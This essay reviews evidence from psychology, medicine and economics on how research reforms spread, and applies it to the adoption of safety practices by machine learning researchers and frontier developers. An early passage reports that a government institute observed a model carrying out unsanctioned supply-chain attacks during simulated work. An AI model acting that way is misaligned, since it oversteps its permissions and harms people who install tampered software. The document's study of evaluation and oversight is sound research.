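# What makes machine learning researchers adopt safety practices: evidence from how reforms spread in psychology, medicine and economics

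## What counts as a safety practice, and how can its spread be measured?

Machine learning researchers build systems by training them on data instead of writing out the rules by hand. A safety practice is something they do to find, reduce or disclose the harm that a model or a result could cause, such as testing a chatbot for knowledge of nerve agents before releasing it. Whether researchers adopt such a practice depends only partly on whether they think it is worthwhile, and the same was true of earlier attempts to change how scientists work.

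The best-documented of those attempts were in psychology, medicine and economics. In each field, some researchers and editors pressed for methodological reform, meaning an organised attempt to change how a whole field designs, runs or reports its research. Others later measured uptake, the share of researchers or papers that follow a practice. Some reforms became routine within months while others stalled for decades, and the differences may help predict what would lead machine learning researchers to adopt safety practices.

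### Four practices and two groups of researchers

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous or whether it will. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs both kinds on advanced models. It tested what models can do by having them attempt a 32-step break-in to a simulated company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Such abilities change quickly; *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security firm Irregular, found that OpenAI's model scored 59% on one set of attack scenarios, compared with 27% for its predecessor. AISI also observed GPT-6 Astra doing simulated work to see what it would do unasked. In September 2026, AISI reported that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often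 than earlier OpenAI models had.

Running a test and reporting it so that others can check it are separate practices. Developers usually report their tests in a system card, the document they publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist of what a system card should say about tests of whether a model can help with chemical and biological weapons, including how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability. If a detail could help an attacker, *STREAM* recommends that the developer leave it out, show it to an independent third party such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report.

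The third practice is stating a paper's foreseeable harms in the paper itself. A team that publishes a better method for cloning voices might add a paragraph on telephone fraud and who is likely to lose money to it. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, began asking authors for such statements in 2020.

The last practice is limiting or staging a release. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest, so that it could watch for misuse before releasing the largest.

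Some safety practices demand far more than others. Writing a paragraph about voice fraud takes an hour, while delaying a release can let a competitor take the market, so a single figure for the uptake of "safety practices" would mean very little.

"Machine learning researchers" also covers two groups who answer to different people. The first is the many researchers who submit papers to conferences, where a programme committee can reject their work. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, counted about 819,000 publications in information and computer science in 2024, up 72% since 2019. That category is much wider than machine learning, but it suggests how little anyone could check by hand. The second group is the staff of frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Many of them write conference papers too, but no programme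 committee reviews their system cards, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that the teams behind the tests often work under intense time pressure. An engineer at such a company also cannot decide alone to stage a release, so the adopter of that practice is the company, and there are only a handful of companies to count.

### What psychology, medicine and economics set out to fix

Psychologists had reason to think that many of their published findings were wrong. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported replications of 100 studies from three leading journals, using the original materials where available and samples large enough to detect the original effects. Results were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce them less than one time in twenty, in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications.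 The average effect was half its original size. A failed replication does not prove the original finding false, since the second study may have missed a real effect or differed in some way that mattered, but chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap this wide. A larger project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested 164 papers from 54 journals, including psychology and economics journals, and 49.3% held up by the same standard. That project's results ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen ways of judging success, so the 36% is not a fixed replication rate.

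The usual explanation for unreliable findings is that researchers had flexibility in how they ran and reported studies, and an incentive to find the novel, positive results that journals preferred. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes how a researcher who can choose when to stop collecting data, whom to exclude and which outcome to report will often find a significant result even when the evidence is weak, without intending to cheat. Reformers proposed preregistration, in which researchers post a time-stamped study plan before they collect or examine the data. They also proposed the Registered Report, an article that a journal accepts based on its plan, before anyone knows the results.

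Medicine adopted such reforms earlier, with the aim of protecting patients. Doctors rely on published trials when they prescribe, so a company that publishes only the trials that went well can make a drug look better than it is. Registering a trial at the start leaves a public record of it even if the results never appear. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and, according to Vaccaro, now holds over half a million entries. Medical editors also backed reporting guidelines, which list the details that a paper of a given type should state. The best known is CONSORT, the guideline for clinical trials. Laboratory research that feeds into medicine has problems too. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe an eight-year attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer papers. The team could carry out only 50 of them, and the effects were on average 85% smaller than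 in the original papers.

In economics, the complaint was that nobody could check the calculations. Economists often work from existing statistics, so an outsider with the data and code should be able to reproduce a table exactly. The *Journal of Money, Credit, and Banking* required authors to deposit both. When researchers checked its archive in 2006, they found entries for only 68 of the 266 articles that should have had one. They tried to reproduce 62 studies and succeeded with 14. A more famous case was a 2010 paper linking high public debt to slow growth, which supporters of austerity in Europe cited. Economists who later redid its analysis found missing data and calculation errors. The reforms that economists adopted emphasized sharing data and code most of all, but also included preregistration and disclosure rules.

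### How a new practice spreads

The standard account of adoption comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, who argued in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983) that good ideas do not spread just because they are good. His best example is scurvy. In 1601 an English captain gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships. Most of them stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships had died by halfway through the voyage. A naval physician confirmed the effect of citrus by experiment in 1747, but the British Navy did not adopt it until 1795, and the merchant fleet not until 1865.

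When an idea does spread, the total number of adopters plotted over time usually makes an S: slow at first, then steep, then flat. The reason is that people learn from one another. If *p* is the share who have already adopted, the simplest version has new adoptions proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), the number who can pass the idea on multiplied by the number left to receive it. Growth is fastest at one half. Rogers divided adopters by how far they fall from the average date of adoption:

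| Group | Share of eventual adopters |
|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% |
| Early adopters | 13.5% |
| Early majority | 34% |
| Late majority | 34% |
| Laggards | 16% |

Rogers set the percentages by dividing up a bell curve, so they are not findings about people. He did claim to observe that innovators are often outsiders whom their neighbours do not particularly respect, while early adopters are the people others consult first. He estimated that adoption takes off somewhere between 10% and 25%, after which its spread is probably impossible to stop.

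Rogers found that people adopt a practice faster when they think it is better than what it replaces, fits their values, is simple, can be tried on a small scale, and gives results that others can see. He admitted that most of the supporting studies measured these qualities after adoption, and that many dealt with American commercial farmers. An S-curve is also easier to draw for an innovation that succeeded. In its first few years, a reform that will stop at 8% of papers looks the same as one that is about to spread widely.

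Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, explains how a practice can stall even where most people favour it. A person's threshold is the share of the group who must act before that person will. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people on the edge of a riot, with thresholds of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%. The first person breaks a window, which is enough for the second to join, and the two of them are enough for the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the second person's threshold were 2% instead of 1%, nobody would follow the first, even though the rest of the crowd was unchanged.

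Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) the share who have acted by time *t*. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. The stopping point depends on the distribution of thresholds, not just their average, so low uptake is poor evidence that researchers oppose a practice.

Suppose five companies would each delay a risky release if at least one rival had already done so. All five accept the practice on that condition, but none adopts it because none will go first. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes a similar problem among frontier developers, where the first company to accept outside attempts to refute its safety claims takes on a disadvantage that its competitors avoid. A rule that binds every company at once removes much of this first-mover disadvantage. Granovetter's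 model of such thresholds is hard to apply in practice because it takes them as given, and in most real groups nobody knows what they are.

### Nosek's ladder

Brian Nosek, a psychologist who co-founded the Center for Open Science, turned ideas like these into a plan for reform. The center's *Strategy for Culture Change* starts from the observation that psychologists already valued transparency, and many knew how to practise it, but hiring and promotion rewarded frequent publication in prestigious journals. Persuasion alone could even make matters worse, by leaving people convinced but unable to act. The plan therefore has five levels, each depending on the one below. The names of the levels and levers used here come from slides by Nosek (2018), except that "normal" replaces his "normative".

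| Rung | Lever | What the Center built or promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Make it possible | Infrastructure | The Open Science Framework, a site for posting plans, data and materials |
| Make it easy | User interface and experience | Links to tools researchers already use, such as GitHub and Dropbox |
| Make it normal | Communities | Journal badges on papers that preregister or share data |
| Make it rewarding | Incentives | Registered Reports, which offer publication whatever the result |
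| Make it required | Policy | Model transparency guidelines for journals, funders and universities |

The ladder is a strategy, not a finding, and its author runs the infrastructure on the bottom rung. Its main empirical claim is that higher rungs fail without the lower ones. The economics journal with the near-empty archive loosely fits that claim, since it had a requirement and three-quarters of the articles did not comply with it. But a simpler explanation, that nobody was checking, fits just as well. The ladder has no separate rung for compliance checks, in which someone other than a paper's author verifies that the practice was followed.

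### Three ways to count

The easiest way to measure uptake is to count rules, such as how many journals require data or how many companies have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks a developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. This measures what journals and companies promise, which can differ from what they do. The economics journal's policy required every paper to share its data, but an inspection of its archive found data for only 26% of them.

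Surveys of what researchers do can cover work that never gets published, but people who care about a reform are more likely to answer, and "yes" may mean once or always. Classifying people as adopters can also hide differences in how they use a practice. Rogers recalled interviewing an Iowa farmer in 1954 who described at length his own peculiar way of using a new weed spray, and Rogers simply recorded him as an adopter.

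Inspection, which means reading the papers, is laborious but usually gives the most trustworthy figure. Shortcuts can miscount. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams counted NeurIPS papers that mention the code-hosting site GitHub as a rough sign of shared code, but a paper can mention GitHub because it used somebody else's code. Even with careful reading, the result depends on the standard the reader applies. Navaie read ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and found that nine discussed their remaining risks or limitations in some substance. When he scored a different set of eight influential papers for structured, quantified accounts of uncertainty, they scored near zero. Both samples are tiny, and Navaie, who proposes a code of conduct to fill the gap, did most of the scoring himself. A firmer finding is that none of the ten alignment papers cited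 an independent check of its central claim. Even with so small a sample, the true rate is unlikely to exceed 28%.

For frontier developers, inspection means reading system cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three system cards from spring 2025 with the STREAM checklist. All three predate the checklist, so the comparison gives a baseline, not a measure of compliance. Inspection can also understate how much testing companies do, because it misses tests they ran but did not publish, while counting safety frameworks can overstate it.

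### Truth and harm

The main reason to doubt the whole comparison is that the older reforms aimed at true findings, while safety practices aim to prevent harm to third parties. Preregistering gives a psychologist a result that colleagues have more reason to believe, whereas holding back a dangerous model mostly benefits strangers. Navaie adds that most AI research only has to show that a system works, while safety research has to show that something will not happen, which no number of successes can establish.

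Diffusion research gives this worry some support. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, observed that preventive innovations such as seat belts and vaccination spread slowly, partly because the reward comes late. The reward is also invisible, since nobody can point to the accident that did not occur. If safety practices spread the way seat belts did, psychology's record will make their prospects look better than they are.

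This contrast is only partial, however. Trial registration also protects third parties, namely patients, and a safety evaluation is itself an experiment, open to the same abuses as any other. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number, under 2,430 combinations of model, wording and analysis. The effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative, depending on the combination. A developer that reports one combination out of thousands has the same selective-reporting problem that psychology had, and preregistration is an obvious remedy. The record of earlier reforms should therefore be a fair guide to how researchers will adopt better ways of running and reporting evaluations. It is a much weaker guide to how they will adopt limits on releases, which have no close counterpart among those reforms, since most of them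 pushed researchers to publish more.

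## Why do researchers who support a reform often not practise it?

Most psychologists who answer surveys approve of preregistering studies and sharing data, yet most psychology papers have neither a preregistration nor shared data. Machine learning researchers may have a similar gap between what they support and what they do. Large majorities of them say in surveys that safety deserves attention, but nobody has examined their papers nearly as thoroughly as psychology papers.

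### What psychology papers contain

The best figures for psychology come from two studies led by Tom Hardwicke. His teams read articles by hand and tried to open whatever the authors claimed to have shared. The baseline study, *Estimating the Prevalence of Transparency and Reproducibility-Related Research Practices in Psychology (2014–2017)* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2021), sampled 250 articles at random from about 225,000 in a large database. Of these, 188 analysed data, so they could have had a preregistration or a dataset to share.

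*Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise for articles published in 2022. It covered 200 articles from psychology journals in general and 200 from the fifty journals with the highest impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. Two people coded each article independently and counted a plan, dataset or script only if they could open it without writing to anyone.

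| Practice | All journals, 2014–2017 | All journals, 2022 | Prominent journals, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | 2% | 7% | 14% |
| Data | 2% | 14% | 16% |
| Analysis scripts | 1% | 8.5% | 14% |
| Research materials | 10% | 16% | 19% |
| Conflict-of-interest statement | 39% | 76% | 73% |

Every practice became more common, but the ones reformers campaigned for stayed rare. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for preregistration across all journals in 2022 is 2.5% to 12%, so the true share could be slightly above the earlier figure or several times as high.

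The 2% baseline overstates early uptake. It comes from four articles, all of which used clinical trial registries that medicine had built for its own reasons. None of the four preregistrations included an analysis plan. By 2022, eight of the 200 articles from psychology journals in general had a plan on the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, the sites that psychology's own reformers promoted. The kind of preregistration those reformers wanted had therefore grown from zero to about 4% of articles.

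The counting rules were also generous. An article counted as sharing data if it shared a single file, even if most of what a reader would need was missing, and nobody checked whether researchers had followed their plans. Only 7% of the 2022 articles from journals in general shared both data and scripts, both of which an outsider usually needs to redo the calculations.

A conflict-of-interest statement takes one sentence, which in most cases says that there is no conflict. The share of papers with one nearly doubled, to 76%, over the same years in which the share with a preregistration rose slowly to 7%.

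### What psychologists report about themselves

Surveys give a much more favourable picture. *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* (Ferguson, Littman and colleagues, 2023) asked economists, political scientists, psychologists and sociologists about posting data and code and about preregistration. More than half of the respondents favoured preregistration, though it had less support than posting data or code. Based on respondents' memories of when they started, the share who had used at least one open practice rose from 49% to 87% over a decade.

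In *A registered report survey of open research practices in psychology departments*, Silverstein, Pennington and colleagues (2024) asked psychologists in Britain and Ireland to rate how often they used each practice, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), and counted 5 or above as regular use. By that standard, 46% regularly preregistered their hypotheses and 53% regularly put their data in a repository. A larger share, 62%, said they had preregistered at least one study as lead researcher.

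*Awareness and use of open research practices* (Pennington, Norris and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent survey and the largest of the three whose samples are known in detail, with responses from 3,017 researchers in 45 countries. Among the psychologists, 91% had heard of preregistration and more than half had used it. Registered Reports are more demanding, and although 80% had heard of them, only 25% had used them.

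Around half of psychologists report that they preregister, yet 93% of psychology papers have no preregistration that a reader can open. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of people, not papers. If 62% of psychologists have preregistered at some point, and each of them did so for one paper in ten, then about 6% of papers will have a preregistration. This explains the "ever used" figures well, but it is a weaker explanation for the 46% who reported preregistering regularly.

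Those regular users may be unusual. Only about 6% of the psychologists whom Silverstein and colleagues tried to reach gave a usable answer. If 46% of those respondents preregister regularly and nobody else does, the share among all the psychologists approached is under 3%. The true share is surely higher, but the survey alone cannot rule out a very low one. Pennington and colleagues recruited largely through networks that promote reproducible research, and their respondents who belonged to an open research initiative reported far more use than those who did not.

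(Collecting answers more widely has its own dangers. When Silverstein and colleagues posted their link on social media, bots filled in the questionnaire, some of them with fluent comments on the benefits of open research. The team had added a question asking whether respondents had recently been on a trip to Mars, and 442 responses failed it. Of 2,366 responses, they kept 602.)

Wording explains some of the rest, at least for data. In 2022, 46% of articles across psychology journals stated that their data were available, which is close to the 53% of psychologists who reported sharing. Hardwicke and colleagues could get the data for only 14%. Most of the others offered the data "upon request", and earlier studies had found that authors often ignore or refuse such requests. Authors who write that phrase may believe that they share their data, although the survey asked specifically about repositories.

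The articles and surveys also cover different times and places. Articles published in 2022 report studies planned earlier, in many countries, while the surveys came later and drew disproportionately on researchers in Europe. Together these differences could account for much of the gap in reported use. They do not explain why so many supporters publish so many papers without sharing a plan or data.

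Thomas, Bourg and Saxe (2025), in *Beliefs about social dynamics and open science*, provide the best evidence that the support is real and not just a result of enthusiasts answering surveys. They visited 26 laboratory meetings at an American research university and handed out a questionnaire. Most people did not know beforehand what the visit was about, and 299 of the 315 present (95%) completed the questionnaire, which leaves little room for self-selection. Support for sharing manuscripts, data and code was about as high as among people at the same university who had chosen to answer an emailed survey. However, the sample came only from one university's science departments, and the questions did not cover preregistration, which is more controversial.

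### Concern among machine learning researchers

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 524 who responded, about 17% of those invited, 68% thought AI safety should have higher priority than it did. The survey took place three years before ChatGPT was released, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (10%) answered. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

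The 77% majority did not depend on safety specialists, who made up only about 9% of respondents. Even if all the specialists agreed, around 75% of the others must have agreed too. But Field's respondents were less united than the 77% suggests. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Since 77 and 43 add up to 120, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want engineers to worry about it, but holding both views is weak evidence that they will give up a month to run safety evaluations.

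Many respondents also knew little about the work they were endorsing. Field asked about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly, and 58% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. By contrast, nearly all the psychologists whom Pennington and colleagues surveyed had heard of preregistration. Ignorance is therefore a plausible explanation for low uptake in machine learning, and better teaching might help.

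The answers to the two surveys of machine learning researchers can't be compared directly with what researchers report in their papers, because the questions were about what the field should care about. Psychologists, by contrast, answered questions about specific practices in their own work. Agreeing that researchers should be concerned takes no effort and commits nobody to a particular test or disclosure. To measure the gap between support and practice properly, someone would have to draw a random sample of machine learning papers, decide which ones described systems that could cause harm, and count how many of those reported a relevant safety practice.

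The closest evidence is Navaie's pilot count of ten alignment papers. Most of the papers discussed their remaining risks, but none cited an independent check. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, meaning how the system behaved when someone was trying to make it fail. One paper met his standard for transparency, and one met his standard for complete reporting.

Only the three papers on safety testing and the one on robustness included adversarial results, and in both areas attacking the system is the subject of the research. The four papers on training models from human feedback included none, and neither did the two on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If that pattern holds in a larger sample, adversarial testing is a speciality of some researchers rather than a common practice across the field.

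The zero is weak evidence. Navaie's registered plan calls for at least thirty papers and a second coder, and the pilot had neither. A new paper could also almost never pass his test, because outsiders usually check a result after it is published, too late for the original paper to cite them. It would be fairer to search the literature for checks published in the few years after each paper.

His separate scoring of eight influential papers also makes the finding a little less clear. He describes independent verification as scoring near zero in every group of papers, but the accompanying table gives three of the four groups between 0.75 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is partial credit. The papers may have earned those marks for releasing code, since the principle combines adversarial checks with ordinary reproducibility.

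The pilot does show that sympathy for safety is not enough to make researchers adopt safety practices. The papers were by alignment researchers, who presumably care about whether AI systems are safe. Nearly all of them wrote candidly about their papers' limitations, which takes an afternoon, but they generally did not commission another team to attack the result, which takes money and weeks of that team's time.

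### Time, money and careers

Researchers mostly blame their circumstances. Pennington and colleagues let respondents choose up to five things that would help them use more open practices. The most common choices were incentives from funders, institutions or regulators (52%), dedicated funding (47%), recognition in hiring and promotion (42%) and more training (42%). Only 13% chose more positive opinions about open research, and fewer than 2% said they had no plans to take it up. Fewer than 8% marked any given practice as not applicable to their research.

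Silverstein and colleagues found much the same among psychologists, who rated the idea of open research highly but gave their lowest ratings to time, money and incentives. Respondents who knew of support at their university, such as a working group or a designated lead, averaged 4.4 on a seven-point scale of how much they used open research, against 3.9 for those who reported none. Support may increase use, or people who already use open research may be more likely to know what support exists.

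In that survey, the researchers tried to predict overall use of open research practices from six features of each person's situation and outlook. The strongest predictor was habit, measured by statements such as "I automatically think about the open research elements". This is partly circular, since someone with a habit of sharing data is by definition someone who shares data. The result for reflective motivation, which included believing that open research is good and planning to do more of it, is more informative about why approval has so little effect. Reflective motivation was associated with higher use when taken alone, but it no longer made a clear difference once the other features were in the model.

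Researchers may not give their real reasons in self-reports of this kind, because "I would do it if somebody paid me" is more comfortable to say than "I would rather write another paper". But the first answer could still be true, and there is a well-known argument that a field can drift towards poor methods even when nobody in it prefers them.

### How competition can select for poor methods

Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath made that argument in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), using a computer simulation of competing laboratories. The more effort a laboratory puts into each study, the fewer false positives it gets, but it also completes fewer studies and publishes fewer papers. Laboratories that publish a lot are more likely to have their methods copied, as happens when their students start their own laboratories. The simulation repeats this over many generations, with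 small random changes in effort each time.

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, laboratories' average effort fell and the share of published findings that were false rose, although no laboratory cheated or decided to lower its standards. Smaldino and McElreath also let laboratories replicate one another's work, and those whose results failed to replicate lost reputation. This slowed the decline but did not stop it.

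A simplified, invented example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose careful laboratories publish three papers a year and hasty ones publish four, and each new generation of laboratories copies the two styles in proportion to the number of papers each produced. The ratio of careful to hasty laboratories shrinks by a quarter every generation. If careful laboratories start at 90% of the field, they fall to about 34% after ten generations, even though no laboratory has changed its style.

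Even if every scientist in the example sincerely supported careful methods, the hasty ones would still train more of the next generation. The same argument applies to a safety evaluation if it takes a month that a rival spends on another paper. It would not apply to a practice that doesn't reduce output, or that makes it easier to get papers accepted.

The model shows only that selection could produce a gap between researchers' values and their methods. Its conclusion depends on the assumptions that careful work reduces output and that successful laboratories pass on their methods, which will hold better in some fields than in others. Open practices became more common in psychology between 2014 and 2022 even though competition for academic jobs continued, which shows that something can counteract this selection.

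Thomas and colleagues tested a related idea, that researchers who see their field as competitive will be less willing to share. They asked people how strongly they agreed, for example, that success in their field was a zero-sum game or that they had to be wary of others stealing ideas. They then asked how important it was to share manuscripts, data and code, and whether people planned to share them with their next publication. People who saw their field as hierarchical and competitive were no less supportive of sharing than others, both in the emailed survey, which had 271 respondents, and in the laboratory meetings.

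This counts against the simple explanation that researchers withhold data because they see their field as competitive. The evidence is limited, though, because nearly everyone favoured sharing, which left little variation to explain, and people may plan to share more than they eventually do. The result is also compatible with Smaldino and McElreath's argument, because selection puts a laboratory that publishes less at a disadvantage whether or not its members think their field is highly competitive.

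### Misjudging other people

In the same study, researchers said they shared their own work mainly to cooperate with colleagues and benefit the public. They thought prestige and requirements from funders, institutions or the head of the laboratory played a larger role when others in their field shared. This difference appeared in both samples.

Thomas and colleagues infer that researchers underestimate their peers, and suggest that telling people how widely others support open science might increase uptake, but they did not test this. Their data would look the same if researchers judged their colleagues accurately and overrated their own motives, since most people like to think their motives are better than average. The study also compared motives and did not measure how many colleagues researchers think support open science. Showing that researchers underestimate support would require asking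 them what share of their colleagues favour a practice and comparing their guesses with the real figure.

Still, the possibility matters because a mistaken belief about others can sustain itself. If a researcher thinks that her colleagues share data only when forced, and sharing is worthwhile only when many others do it, she will not share hers voluntarily. Her colleagues will then see one more person who does not share.

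### When adoption pays only if others adopt

Suppose, with invented numbers, that adopting a practice takes a researcher 10 units of effort and brings a private benefit of 2, perhaps because a written plan makes the analysis quicker. Adopters also gain 16 times *s*, where *s* is the share of their peers who have adopted. Preregistration could plausibly bring a benefit that grows with adoption in this way, because once it is common, reviewers know how to read a plan and hiring committees give credit for one.

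The net gain from adopting is 2 + 16*s* − 10, or 16*s* − 8, which is positive only when *s* is above 50%. At 45%, an adopter loses 0.8, so people give up the practice, which makes adopting even less worthwhile for those who remain. At 55%, an adopter gains 0.8, so others join in. Eventually everyone adopts the practice or no one does, depending on whether *s* starts above or below 50%.

If everyone adopts, each researcher is 8 units better off than if nobody does. But a researcher who adopts alone loses 10 units and gets back only 2, which is the simplest form of the first-mover disadvantage. All of them could therefore prefer that everyone adopt, say so in surveys, and still be right not to go first.

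Real researchers differ, and a few will find the practice easy or enjoy it. Suppose the burden is 1 instead of 10 for 7% of them. They will adopt the practice regardless of what others do. The rest would still be about 6.9 worse off if they also adopted it, so uptake stays at 7%. Preregistration in psychology also happened to be at 7% in 2022, but it had risen from 2% a few years earlier, and we can't tell from two points in time whether it has stopped rising.

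Now add a penalty for not adopting, such as a lost chance of publication. What matters is the expected penalty, meaning its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it. With an expected penalty of *f*, the threshold becomes:

*s* = (8 − *f*) / 16

In this model, a penalty of 16 that falls on one offender in ten is an expected penalty of 1.6, which lowers the threshold from 50% to 40%. If the same penalty falls on one offender in two, the expected penalty is 8, which removes the threshold altogether. A strict rule that nobody enforces therefore has no effect, and enforcement can matter more than severity. Making the practice easier works equally well. Software that saves 1.6 units of effort lowers the threshold to 40% without any penalty, and so does a reward of the same size.

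Researchers may also abandon a practice because they underestimate how many of their peers have adopted it. If 60% have adopted, each of them gains 1.6. If they believe that only 30% have, they expect to lose 3.2 and will give up a practice that was benefiting them. Correcting the belief would be enough to keep them using it, but only because uptake really was above the threshold. Telling psychologists in 2022 that 7% of papers had a preregistration would instead have given them an accurate reason not to preregister.

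### When the benefit goes to everyone

That example assumes that only adopters benefit from widespread adoption, which is doubtful for many safety practices. If careful testing prevents a disaster that would have turned the public against AI, a company that did no testing benefits as much as those that did.

Suppose, then, that everyone receives the 16*s*, whether they adopt or not. An adopter now gives up 10, gets back 2 and has no noticeable effect on the 16*s*, so adopting loses 8 at any level of uptake. There is no threshold above which adopting becomes worthwhile, and even an adopter surrounded by other adopters does better by quitting. Adopting becomes worthwhile only if the expected penalty for not adopting is above 8, or if savings and rewards for adopters total more than 8.

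Adoption is slightly easier to achieve in a small group. With five companies, one company's decision moves *s* by 20 percentage points, so it gets back 3.2 of the benefit it creates, and the penalty only has to exceed 4.8. This suggests that a frontier developer has more reason to act alone than any one of thousands of conference authors, although it may also have much more to lose.

Navaie describes the first-mover problem among AI companies as a coordination failure, as in the threshold example. The company that goes first pays for documentation, disclosure and staff time, while its competitors can spend the same resources on releasing a more capable model sooner, which helps them raise money and hire. He does not estimate these costs, so his analysis does not show how strong an incentive to go first would have to be.

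Navaie proposes three ways to change these incentives. Conferences and journals could accept major safety claims only if someone independent had tried to refute them, so that authors who skipped the check would lose a publication. Funders could set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets to pay for these attempts, which would spread the cost over the whole field. Regulators could write similar requirements into codes of practice and government purchasing rules, so that a company that met them would find it easier to sell its product. He would begin with the conferences and funders because he thinks regulation will take too long.

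That order suits academic researchers better than companies. No conference reviews a company's system card, and losing a research grant matters little to a business with billions of dollars in revenue. Navaie also worries that heavier requirements would favour rich laboratories over small ones, and wants the requirements to come with shared testing tools and computing credits. In the example, the cost of 10 is an average, and a graduate student without access to a large model may face a cost of 30.

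He concedes that none of his proposals would remove the disadvantage for a laboratory that competes purely on capability. This is not fully consistent with calling the problem one of coordination. If the problem were only coordination, the rest would adopt once a majority had. But a company that gains by releasing early while its rivals hold back is still tempted to defect, however many others adopt.

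The two cases need different policies, and a temporary penalty for not adopting the practice would show which case applies. In the threshold example, the penalty can end once it has raised uptake above 50%, because adopting the practice is then in each researcher's own interest. If the benefit goes to everyone, whether or not they adopt the practice, uptake should fall as soon as the penalty ends.

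## Do reforms spread when they pay the people who adopt them?

A practice that benefits the people who adopt it should spread even if nobody is penalized for refusing. Economics is the best place to test this, because over about thirty years economists changed how they establish cause and effect without a general rule requiring it. Psychology and medicine allow a different test, because journals in those fields added small rewards for practices that most researchers had ignored.

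### New designs in economics

Until the 1980s, economists studying whether a job training programme raised wages usually compared people who had taken it with people who had not, and adjusted for differences such as age and schooling. The adjustment fails if the people who enrol are more determined, because surveys rarely record determination. In 1983 the economist Edward Leamer complained that "hardly anyone takes data analysis seriously".

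Three years later, Robert LaLonde gave economists good reason to doubt their older methods. Clancy's essay *How a field fixes itself* describes how he studied a training programme that had assigned its places at random, so a simple comparison could reliably show that the training had raised incomes by just under $900 in 1979. When he applied the older methods to the same question, their estimates varied widely, and some were wrong by more than $1,000.

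Economists increasingly looked for cases in which something close to chance had determined who received a treatment. Researchers arrange this themselves in a randomised trial, while in a natural experiment it results from a new law or an accident of geography.

The most popular of the new designs is difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one state raises its minimum wage and its neighbour does not. Restaurants in the first state employ 20 people on average before the change and 21 after, while restaurants next door go from 23 to 21. The estimated effect is the change in the first state minus the change in the second:

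(21 − 20) − (21 − 23) = 3

A before-and-after comparison would have put the law's effect at one extra job per restaurant instead of three. The estimate of three assumes that employment in the two states would have moved in parallel without the law. That assumption may be false, but readers can see it and dispute it.

Regression discontinuity, another of these designs, compares people just above and just below a cutoff, such as the mark needed to enter a selective school. Economists call the shift towards such methods the credibility revolution.

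### How far the designs spread

For *Technology and Big Data Are Changing Economics*, Currie, Kleven and Zwiers (2019) searched the text of 10,324 working papers in applied microeconomics, which studies things like wages, health and schools. The papers came from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that circulates research before journals publish it. In 1980 about 4% of the papers discussed identification, meaning how a study separates cause from correlation. By 2018 about 50% did. Over 40% mentioned an experimental or quasi-experimental design. Difference-in-differences was almost absent before 1990 but appeared in nearly a quarter of papers by 2018.

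Other parts of economics moved later. *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2024) extended the count to finance and macroeconomics. In an update with the same title, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) found that 63% of 2024 papers in applied microeconomics mentioned these designs, compared with 47% in finance and 39% in macroeconomics and other fields. The shares in the two slower groups were about the same as the share in applied microeconomics in 2008–2010.

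A paper can mention a design without using it, so these figures overstate uptake. In *Causal Claims in Economics*, Garg and Fetzer (2025) used a language model to extract the claims from 44,852 working papers and record the kind of evidence supporting each. The average share of claims supported by one of the new designs or a closely related one was 7.7% in 1990, 8.6% in 2000, 21.5% in 2010 and 31.7% in 2020. By this stricter measure, the rise was still large, but almost all of it came after 2000.

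### Did the designs win publications?

The obvious explanation is that economists who used these designs got better publications. Publishing in one of five leading journals matters a great deal for an economist's career, and about 11% of the papers in Garg and Fetzer's collection appeared in one. Papers whose claims all rested on the new designs were 2.7 percentage points more likely to appear in these journals than papers with no such claims, an increase of about a quarter. Papers with twice as many such claims had 11% more citations. Papers that made more claims of other kinds had no similar advantage.

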